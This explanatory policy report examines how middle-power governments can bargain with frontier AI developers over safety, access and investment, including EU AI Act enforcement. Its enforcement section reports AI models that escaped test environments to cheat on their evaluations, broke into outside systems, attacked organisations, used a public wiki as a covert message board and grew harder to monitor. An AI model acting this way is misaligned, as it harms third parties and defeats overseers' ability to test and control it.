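# What bargaining leverage middle-power governments have over frontier AI developers

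## Who is bargaining, and over what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI also train very large models in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others in China. Few companies do this work because it is so expensive. Training one model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated computing power behind notable models and finds that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU and its member states have offered up to €10 billion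 of public money for up to seven large computing sites, and hope to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors.

Most governments therefore deal with these companies as outsiders. These governments want the models for their hospitals, armies and firms. They also worry that the same models could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and the decisions that raise or lower these risks are made in another country.

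### Why the developer's home matters

A licence works only if the authority can stop someone who acts without one. If Congress chose, the United States could forbid companies to train large models without a licence, inspect their data centres, fine them and take their directors to court. Canada can do none of this to OpenAI, because the company, most of its chips and most of its engineers are in the United States. By the time a model reaches a Canadian user, the developer has settled what the model can do and what it will refuse to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, yet people can produce them wherever the model is available.

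Canada can still set conditions on sale and use within its territory, but those conditions influence training only as far as the developer cares about selling there.

Schwab and colleagues say such states share the problem of governing models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. This slightly overstates the tax problem, since any country can tax a developer's local sales. But most of the profit arises elsewhere, and that is the part that would matter if AI put many people out of work. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy writer Leicht points out that the United States can tax AI developers to reduce the harm from job losses at home.

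### Which states are middle powers

States in this position are usually called middle powers, but writers define the term differently. Scholars of international relations tend to look at armies, regional influence and conduct in international bodies. Leicht uses "AI middle powers" for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes a narrower group of "technological swing states", which have both technical capacity and enough freedom of action to mediate between the two great powers.

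Schwab and colleagues instead define middle powers by their position in the AI economy. A middle power in their sense hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. But its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some control over how others use the model and what the developer must demonstrate. They chose this definition because one based on wealth would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers anywhere. It is also more useful for studying bargaining, because it groups governments that need something from a company they do not govern. Middle powers by this definition include the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

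France and Canada are borderline cases because each is home to a company that trains its own general-purpose models, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. To decide such cases, Schwab and colleagues used the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above that threshold by 30 July 2026.

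Mistral has since released Large 4, in October, after training it for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A rough calculation still puts it below the threshold. If each chip peaks at about 5 × 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 percent of that, 4,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in sixty days. The model's performance also suggests that it falls below the threshold. Mistral reported that Large 4 led other open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on some coding tests, but in blind comparisons of code, human graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78 percent of the time.

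Having a domestic developer such as Mistral only partly changes a government's bargaining position. France can legislate how Mistral trains its models, but that doesn't restrain OpenAI. Mistral's presence also gives the French government a national champion to protect when it writes rules for all developers.

The UK is also hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, so the UK hosts a frontier developer unless one counts the developer as Google, which is based in California. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats that sale as a cautionary tale and a major strategic loss.

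### What leverage is

Leverage is the ability to get another party to agree to something it would otherwise refuse, by changing what it gains from agreeing or loses by refusing. A lever is a specific means of doing this.

Suppose a tenant's boiler is failing and her lease is up for renewal. She wants the landlord to replace the boiler, which would cost him £1,500. Her leverage is that she can refuse to renew, which would leave the flat empty for two months and lose him £2,400 in rent. On these figures he ought to buy the boiler. But moving would cost her £2,000, and a working boiler is worth perhaps £800 to her, so he may rightly decide that she is bluffing. Her threat to leave is not credible, because carrying it out would cost her more than she would gain.

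Now suppose a similar flat with a good boiler comes free across the road, and moving there would cost her only £300. This improves her outside option, which is what she gets if there is no agreement, so the landlord now has reason to take the same words seriously. His outside option matters just as much. If three people are already waiting for her flat, he loses nothing when she leaves.

A developer that walks away from a middle power still has the rest of the world, above all its home market. Leicht thinks that if much of the world brought in rules that slowed AI companies' revenue, the American and Chinese domestic markets might still sustain progress, though investors would be less ambitious. The government's outside option is the next-best model that its firms and public services could use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls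 the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". The smaller this premium is, the more easily a country that loses the best model can get by with another.

Outside options also change, sometimes because of the threat itself. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

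A government can use leverage by offering, withholding or imposing something. A tenant who wants a repair has the same three options. She can offer the landlord something he would not otherwise get, such as a three-year lease. She can withhold something he was counting on by moving out. Or she can impose the repair by calling the council's housing inspector, who can order it whether or not the landlord agrees. A government offers when it finds a developer a site with a power connection, withholds when it keeps the developer off a list of approved suppliers, and imposes when it passes a law with fines attached. Offering and withholding work by influencing the developer's choice, whereas imposing does not need the developer's consent but does need a court or regulator that can make the company obey.

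### What governments want in return

A government that holds a lever can spend it on three quite different things.

The first is a safety term, a commitment by the developer that reduces the risk from its models. The benefit spreads well beyond the country that bargained for it, because people in other countries usually use the same model.

The second is an access guarantee, a promise that the country's government or firms can keep using the developer's best models. Interest in these guarantees grew after the June 2026 directive, in which the US government temporarily required licences to provide Anthropic's two most advanced models to any foreign person. Chatham House advises countries to offer frontier companies some specialised capability in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. The research organisation Forethought proposes that democracies such as the UK and Japan help the United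 States stay ahead of China and secure continued access in return. It concedes that securing this access is hard, since it is unclear what the UK could do if Washington refused. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that people who treat the latest models as indispensable to Europe end up willing to give almost anything for them, including incentives on energy and permits for the big cloud companies.

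The third is investment in data centres, offices, research partnerships and jobs. Schwab and colleagues study only the control of risk, but they acknowledge that getting a fair share of the benefits is more pressing for many governments.

One agreement can mix these aims. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada in October 2026, sets out what Cohere will do in return for a public stake of up to $1.6 billion. By 2030, the company will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It will stay incorporated in Canada and keep a Canadian headquarters, which matters because Cohere had agreed a month earlier to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha and run head offices in both Toronto and Berlin. It will also invest in research partnerships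 and "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages as the company reports its progress. The jobs and infrastructure commitments have numerical targets and a deadline, but the safety commitment has neither, and the word "keep" suggests that Cohere was already working with the institute.

The United Arab Emirates struck a larger bargain. According to Chatham House, it used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. The bargain secured investment and access, neither of which makes a model safer.

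### Safety terms, from weakest to strongest

"Safety" in an agreement can mean anything from a document on a website to a veto over a product. The terms below run from weakest to strongest, based on how much control over a model the developer gives up.

1. Publish a safety policy. The developer writes down which dangers it watches for and how it means to respond, and can rewrite the document later.
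2. Publish test results with each new model, including the bad ones.
3. Report serious incidents to an authority. Schwab and colleagues break this duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how long the developer has, and what follows if it stays silent. If any part is missing, they argue, nobody can enforce the duty in practice.
4. Maintain stated security measures, for instance against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
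5. Allow pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests the model before release. A good term fixes how long the testers have and what they may see. Under today's voluntary arrangements, evaluators complain of uneven access and of having days rather than weeks.
6. Let an outside auditor inspect internal records and check that the company does what its policy promises.
7. Act on the findings. The developer delays release until it has fixed the serious problems that testers found, or has explained in writing why it will not.
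8. Release the model in the country only with the approval of a public authority.
9. Do not release a model above a stated danger level. The two sides agree in advance on a measurable result, such as a model that can guide an untrained person through the main steps of making a biological weapon. The developer then keeps any such model off every market until it can show that its safeguards hold. A stricter version also halts further training and use inside the company.

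An approval covers one country, and officials may grant it under pressure. A danger level set in advance leaves both sides less room to make concessions, which is why it comes last. It is also rare. None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in middle powers' rules takes effect at a specified capability threshold.

A term higher on the list is not necessarily worth more. A tightly written reporting duty can do more good than a danger level that nobody knows how to measure. A term's value also depends on baseline duties, the measures a developer already owes to others or would take anyway. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and report critical safety incidents to the state. A government that grants a power connection in return for a published policy therefore gains very little, though it would gain something new by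 having the incident reports sent to its own experts.

### The levers

Countries have different kinds of leverage because they occupy different places in the AI supply chain, which runs from minerals and electricity to chips, data and customers. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Japan and South Korea supply memory, materials and production equipment. Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates that cut the cost of running data centres, and Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their highest potential leverage. Skilled workers are another source of leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, which leaves more of them within reach of other governments.

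| Lever | Who holds it | Way of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the market | The EU; national parliaments and regulators | Withhold or impose |
| Data protection law | Data protection authorities | Impose |
| Competition law | Competition authorities, including the European Commission | Impose |
| Public contracts | Ministries, health services, armed forces | Offer or withhold |
| Testing expertise | The UK's AI Security Institute and similar bodies | Offer |
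| Data-centre sites and power | National and local governments, grid operators | Offer or withhold |
| Health records and other public data | Health services, public archives | Offer or withhold |
| Public approval at summits | Host governments | Offer or withhold |
| Companies and researchers based at home | The state where they work | Offer, withhold or impose |
| Chip-making machines and parts | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Withhold |

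Few of these sources of leverage belong to a single ministry. In the UK, for example, data protection and competition authorities decide their cases independently, so a minister cannot promise to end an inquiry if a developer agrees to a safety term. A site may need consent from both the local council and the grid operator, and a health service that offers its records is accountable to its patients.

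## Estimating what a lever is worth before using it

An official can use a few lines of arithmetic to estimate what a lever will obtain, but reliable figures are hard to find. Even rough figures are useful, because they show which guess the estimate depends on.

### Threats

Let *c* be what a safety term would cost the developer, including staff time, delayed releases and lost sales. Let *L* be what the developer would lose if the government carried out its threat, and *p* the chance, in the developer's eyes, that the government would do so. A developer that weighs risks by their average cost accepts the term if

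*c* < *p* × *L*

By this rule, the landlord with the failing boiler should pay for the £1,500 repair if he thinks the tenant is more than 62.5 percent likely to leave, because £1,500 is 62.5 percent of the £2,400 he would lose.

Strictly, *p* is how much agreeing lowers the chance of the penalty. Suppose a company sees a 40 percent chance of a fine if it refuses a term and a 30 percent chance if it agrees. Agreeing lowers the chance by only ten percentage points, so the threat is worth a tenth of the fine. Some risk remains after agreement whenever an independent authority controls the penalty.

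A threat is credible only if the government would gain more than it loses by carrying it out. The losses include the services its public would no longer have and any retaliation by the developer's home government. The gain is easy to overstate because the developer has already refused the term by the time the government acts, so the government cannot count the term's full value. It can count the harm it prevents at home by excluding the model, the chance that the company gives way later, and a reputation that makes its next threat more believable.

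### Offers

For an offer, the developer compares what two countries would give it. Let *V* be what the offer is worth to the developer and *N* what it would get from the next-best country, after subtracting anything that country asks in return. The developer accepts the term if

*c* < *V* − *N*

If two countries offer identical sites and one sets no conditions, the other cannot use its site to obtain any safety term, however much the developer wants to build. But if both ask for the same term, *N* also falls by *c*, and neither country loses the project by insisting. Governments that compete for the same projects therefore have a reason to agree on conditions beforehand.

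### Where between the limits a deal will fall

These formulas give the most that a developer would concede, but it will try to concede less. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict where two bargainers would settle. He assumed that they would not pass up a deal that was better for both, and that two sides in identical positions would do equally well. He also assumed that neither the units of measurement nor the presence of options they would reject anyway should affect the outcome. He proved that only one settlement meets these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

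If the two sides can compensate each other in money, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus, which is the value the agreement creates beyond the two outside options combined. Suppose an agreement would create €100 million of value. Without it, the government would have €20 million and the developer €40 million. The surplus is €40 million, so the government ends up with €40 million and the developer with €60 million.

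If the government then finds another supplier that raises its outside option to €30 million, the surplus shrinks to €30 million, but the government's total rises to €45 million. Each extra euro in its outside option adds fifty cents to its total, even though it never uses the other supplier. An official can use this to compare spending on a fallback with spending on a larger offer.

The equal split is only a starting point. In later versions of the theory, the more patient side gets more than half, which puts a minister who needs an announcement before an election at a disadvantage. A government also can't always trade a safety term for cash, so a real deal may be some distance from the midpoint.

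### Five questions to ask of each lever

1. Does the developer need it? The answer determines *L* or *V*. The price that a company pays for something is a poor guide to this. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a dearer input barely changes the cost of the finished product when the input is a small share of that cost. Losing the input altogether can stop production. An official should therefore ask what the developer would be unable to do without the thing on offer.

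2. Can others supply it? The answer determines *N*. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is by squaring every supplier's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A single supplier scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The most advanced chip-printing machines score 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, whereas the use of frontier models scores only about 1,150. That last figure suggests that governments can switch models easily, but it covers a dozen providers. A ministry that needs the very best model has fewer to choose from.

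3. Can the state really withhold it? The answer determines *p*. The state may lack the legal power, or another body may hold it. It may also be unable to bear the cost. Forethought suggests that middle powers threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, but concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. It also recommends wide use of AI, so that developers lose more if they cut a country off. But wide use also makes it more painful for the country to give up the developer's models, which weakens any threat to do so.

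4. Is it used up once given? A ministry can decline to renew a yearly contract, but it cannot make a company forget a dataset. A building permit loses most of its force once the developer has built. If a lever works only once, the government should hand over its side in stages, as Canada is doing with its payments to Cohere.

5. Does the minister who controls it care about safety? A site might be worth €50 million in concessions, but an energy minister whom voters judge on jobs will probably take all of that in jobs. Officials who want a safety term need to get it into the negotiating mandate before talks begin.

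### Subtracting baseline duties

A government gains little by using even a strong lever to secure something the developer already has to do. The value of a term is the good it does when the developer complies, multiplied by how much the term raises the chance of compliance. If the developer was 95 percent likely to comply anyway, the term can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. Agreeing to repeat an existing duty also requires almost nothing of the developer, so officials should suspect that a term accepted very quickly adds little.

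Many of these duties come from California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the safety policy (which the law calls a framework) and incident reports, the most advanced developers must publish transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk (Goodwin, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen), and the state's Attorney General enforces a civil penalty for breaches (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

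SB 53 largely lets companies choose their own safety practices. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. A foreign government could therefore gain a good deal by asking for a particular safeguard that a developer's framework leaves out.

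New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026), goes further on outside checks by requiring a yearly independent audit of safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). These duties may change, because all three states let developers meet some obligations by following substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). An official should therefore check the baseline again just before signing.

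Developers have also made voluntary promises to the US government. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord. It has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Even Londono, who largely welcomes the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

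In December the signatories agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

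A middle power gains nothing if it now gets a developer to promise in a memorandum of understanding to hire an auditor, because the developer had already made the same promise in an equally unenforceable form. A contract with a penalty would add something, since a company might drop a voluntary pledge. The government would gain more by filling gaps in the promise, for instance with a deadline for the audit and a right to read the results. It could also broaden what the audit covers. The controls in the Reuters report are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an audit of how well a model refuses to help with biological weapons could go beyond them.

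Pre-deployment evaluation also has a baseline. A US executive order of June 2026, separate from the directive that restricted Anthropic's models, set up voluntary early access for the US government. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release plans. Jones Walker doubts that the order changes much. The access period is tied to release to "other trusted partners", a category the order does not define, so the developer largely controls when the period begins. The companies most likely to volunteer also tend to test their models already.

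According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework for this scheme in August but did not publish it, so other governments cannot know exactly what it covers. A middle power that wins access for its own testers gets evidence it might otherwise never see.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A government wants fifteen working days to test each new model before release, and a written reply to its testers' findings. The developer expects this to cost €30 million over the life of the agreement, mostly in staff time and the risk of late releases. No baseline duty already requires either the testing period or the reply.

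The government first offers a research campus with tax relief, which the developer values at €50 million. A neighbouring country offers a similar campus worth €45 million and asks for nothing in return. The government's offer is only €5 million better, so the developer refuses the tests.

Next the government offers a data-centre site that will have a grid connection within a year. The developer values this site at €120 million. The best alternative site would not have power for three years, and the developer values it at €70 million. The difference is now €50 million, so the developer comes out €20 million ahead after paying for the tests. The government still requires the same tests, but this time the developer has no good substitute for the offer.

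The Nash solution suggests what the developer will ask for next. Suppose that providing the connection costs the government €15 million and that the government values the tests at €60 million. The government would gain €45 million from the deal and the developer €20 million, for a total of €65 million. An equal split would give each side €32.5 million, so the official can expect the developer to push for about €12.5 million more, perhaps through a lower connection fee.

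All this assumes the developer trusts the government to deliver the connection on time. If it sees only a 60 percent chance of that, and a late connection would be worthless, the offer's expected value falls from €120 million to €72 million. That is only €2 million more than the rival site's value, so the developer again refuses the tests. It would need to be more than 83 percent confident of on-time delivery to accept them.

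The government could instead threaten to drop the developer from public contracts that bring it €200 million in profit. Whether this works depends on *p*:

| Chance that the government acts (*p*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Response to a term costing €30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | €80 million | Accepts |
| 25% | €50 million | Accepts |
| 15% | €30 million | Indifferent |
| 10% | €20 million | Refuses |

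The contracts are worth the same in every row, but a newspaper report that the health ministry cannot manage without the developer's model could move the company from the second row to the last.

### Usual errors

Levers are easy to count twice. Suppose the developer in the example earns €350 million in the country, including the €200 million from public contracts. A government that threatens both to end the contracts and to close its market is threatening a loss of €350 million, because that figure already includes the contracts. Adding future fines under the EU's AI Act to the profits lost by leaving the market would also overstate the threat, since a company that leaves avoids fines on later sales. Governments can also commit the same lever twice, such as when one ministry promises a site in return for jobs and another promises the same site in return for testing.

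Officials also confuse size with scarcity. A large market makes the threat of exclusion more serious, but a large offer may be worth little if other countries can match it. Something small can provide a lot of leverage, as with gallium, a metal used in some chips. It is a trace by-product of aluminium ore and is not scarce in the ground, but its production scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's index because one country produces almost all of it. Akimitsu also finds that this kind of concentration arises mostly in processing, which other countries could build up, so even a scarce lever may lose its value over time.

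The last common error is to ignore retaliation. Suppose that dropping the developer would cost public services €40 million and gain the government €50 million, so the threat to drop it looks credible. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that Washington responds with tariffs costing the country €300 million, the expected cost rises by €30 million to €70 million, and the government would do better to back down. A developer that makes the same calculation will put *p* close to zero.

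The ministry making a threat may overlook the cost of retaliation because it falls on a sector the ministry doesn't oversee. If a digital ministry drops an AI supplier and the United States responds with a tariff on cars, the car industry bears the cost. Somebody has to add up the costs across the whole government before the minister makes the threat.

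## Making market access conditional on safety

A government that cannot license a developer can still set conditions on what the developer sells in its territory. The EU has gone furthest in doing this. Its 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce them. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

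### Which models the strictest rules cover

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights.

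Under Article 51 (text on activeMind.legal), a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest that presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

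The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Mistral's Large 4, at roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, is below California's threshold but well above the EU's. The strictest EU rules therefore probably apply to a French company as well as to OpenAI, which gives France a reason to care how strictly the Commission interprets them.

### What their developers owe

Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal both reproduce, adds four duties for these models:

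1. Evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development.
3. Report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

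The developer does the evaluation itself and needs no approval before release. Article 55 also sets no fixed deadline for incident reports, so the Commission and a company can disagree about whether a report was late.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explains what these duties involve. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that does not sign has the same duties but must show compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

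### From a question to a recall

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers over models on the market before August 2025 start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The main texts are the European Commission's *Article 93*, its *Article 101* and the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

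| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | The company may dispute that the Act covers the conduct |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The access it demands must suit the purpose of the test |
| Order to reduce risk (Article 93) | Require specific safeguards | An evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
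| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Take the model off the EU market, partly or wholly | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission's evaluation power goes much further than the voluntary testing arrangements that evaluators complain about. Under the procedural rules, it can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer can't watch what the testers try.

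If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and finds an infringement on first inspection, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The "structured dialogue" in Article 93 is useful to an official who wants a particular safety term. Before it orders anything, the AI Office can invite the developer to talk. If the developer offers safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and drop the matter. The company ends the case, and in exchange the Commission gets a specific promise without having to win in court. If the company breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings, and a memorandum of understanding gives a government no comparable power.

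False or incomplete answers to an information request carry the same maximum fine as a breach of the main duties. So information is probably the easiest thing for the Commission to obtain, because it only has to show that an answer was wrong, not that a model was dangerous. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request or dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases.

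### What the fine is worth against a delay

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. If a proper risk assessment delayed a new Gemini model in the EU, and each month of delay cost Google $200 million in profit (an invented figure), the delay would have to last five years to cost as much as the maximum fine. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so the fine would be very large compared with what one model earns in Europe.

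A company that mainly sells AI is in a different position. Suppose it earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU, and a quarter of that depends on having the newest model on sale. Delaying the model's EU release by a month would then cost the company about 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue, and the maximum fine would equal the revenue lost in about seven months of delay. The company's size doesn't affect this comparison, because the loss and the fine are both shares of its revenue.

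The seven-month figure assumes that the company is certain to be fined the maximum. If the company sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum, the expected fine is 0.3 percent of revenue, or about three weeks of delay. If it sees the same chance of a fine a third that size, the threat is worth one week. Fines must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or raise them. These estimates overstate the cost of delay because they treat all lost revenue as lost profit. Even so, a threat of this size could secure a short testing period, like the fifteen working days in the earlier example, but probably not a long postponement.

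If the Commission took all of this company's models off the EU market, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine in under two months. But Europe would also lose access to the models and might face American retaliation, so a developer will consider a full ban unlikely and a restriction on a single model or feature somewhat more likely.

### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

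*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received a request. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that some questions concerned safety and security and others copyright and transparency. The requests reportedly went mostly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. But in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the first requests went to the makers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be true of, for example, an advanced Chinese developer that had not been in contact with the AI Office.

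By then the Commission had real incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

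OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

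In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the break-ins, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its security and risk assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the office also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

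Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission's powers have produced answers and at least one incident report, but no order to make a model safer.

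Staffing may explain some of the caution. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. The two counts may come from different dates, but by either one the unit has little more than one person for each developer that received a request in August. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can order safeguards against a systemic risk, so a shortage of evaluators also limits how often it can issue such orders. It can hire outside experts, but they must have no ties to the developer.

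In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups ask the EU to use all its powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. They also ask it to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

### Whether the Act reaches testing

It is uncertain whether the Commission can punish anyone for the summer's break-ins, because they happened during testing. The Act covers models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for these purposes before then from the definition of a general-purpose model, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

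Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

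The comparison gives a reason to regulate escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act regulates them. A manufacturer whose prototype car rolls off a test track and hits a cyclist may be liable for the injury, but it has not put the car on sale.

The Act itself gives the Commission better arguments. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that open the law, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). So a developer that uses such a model in its own operations before release may already owe the Article 55 duties. But Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a test as putting a system into service, and recitals guide how courts read a law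 without creating duties.

The Commission could also look at models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU. Article 55 requires the developers of those models to assess risks from development as well as use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems easier to defend than the virus comparison, because the Commission would be judging how the company assessed a model that is plainly within the Act's scope. It would still have to show that this model posed the risk, and not only an unreleased one.

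### Whether EU rules change models elsewhere

A safety condition that applies only in Europe protects Europeans from some uses of a model but does little about a dangerous model sold everywhere else. Supporters of EU regulation often answer that its rules spread through the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more than running only the stricter one.

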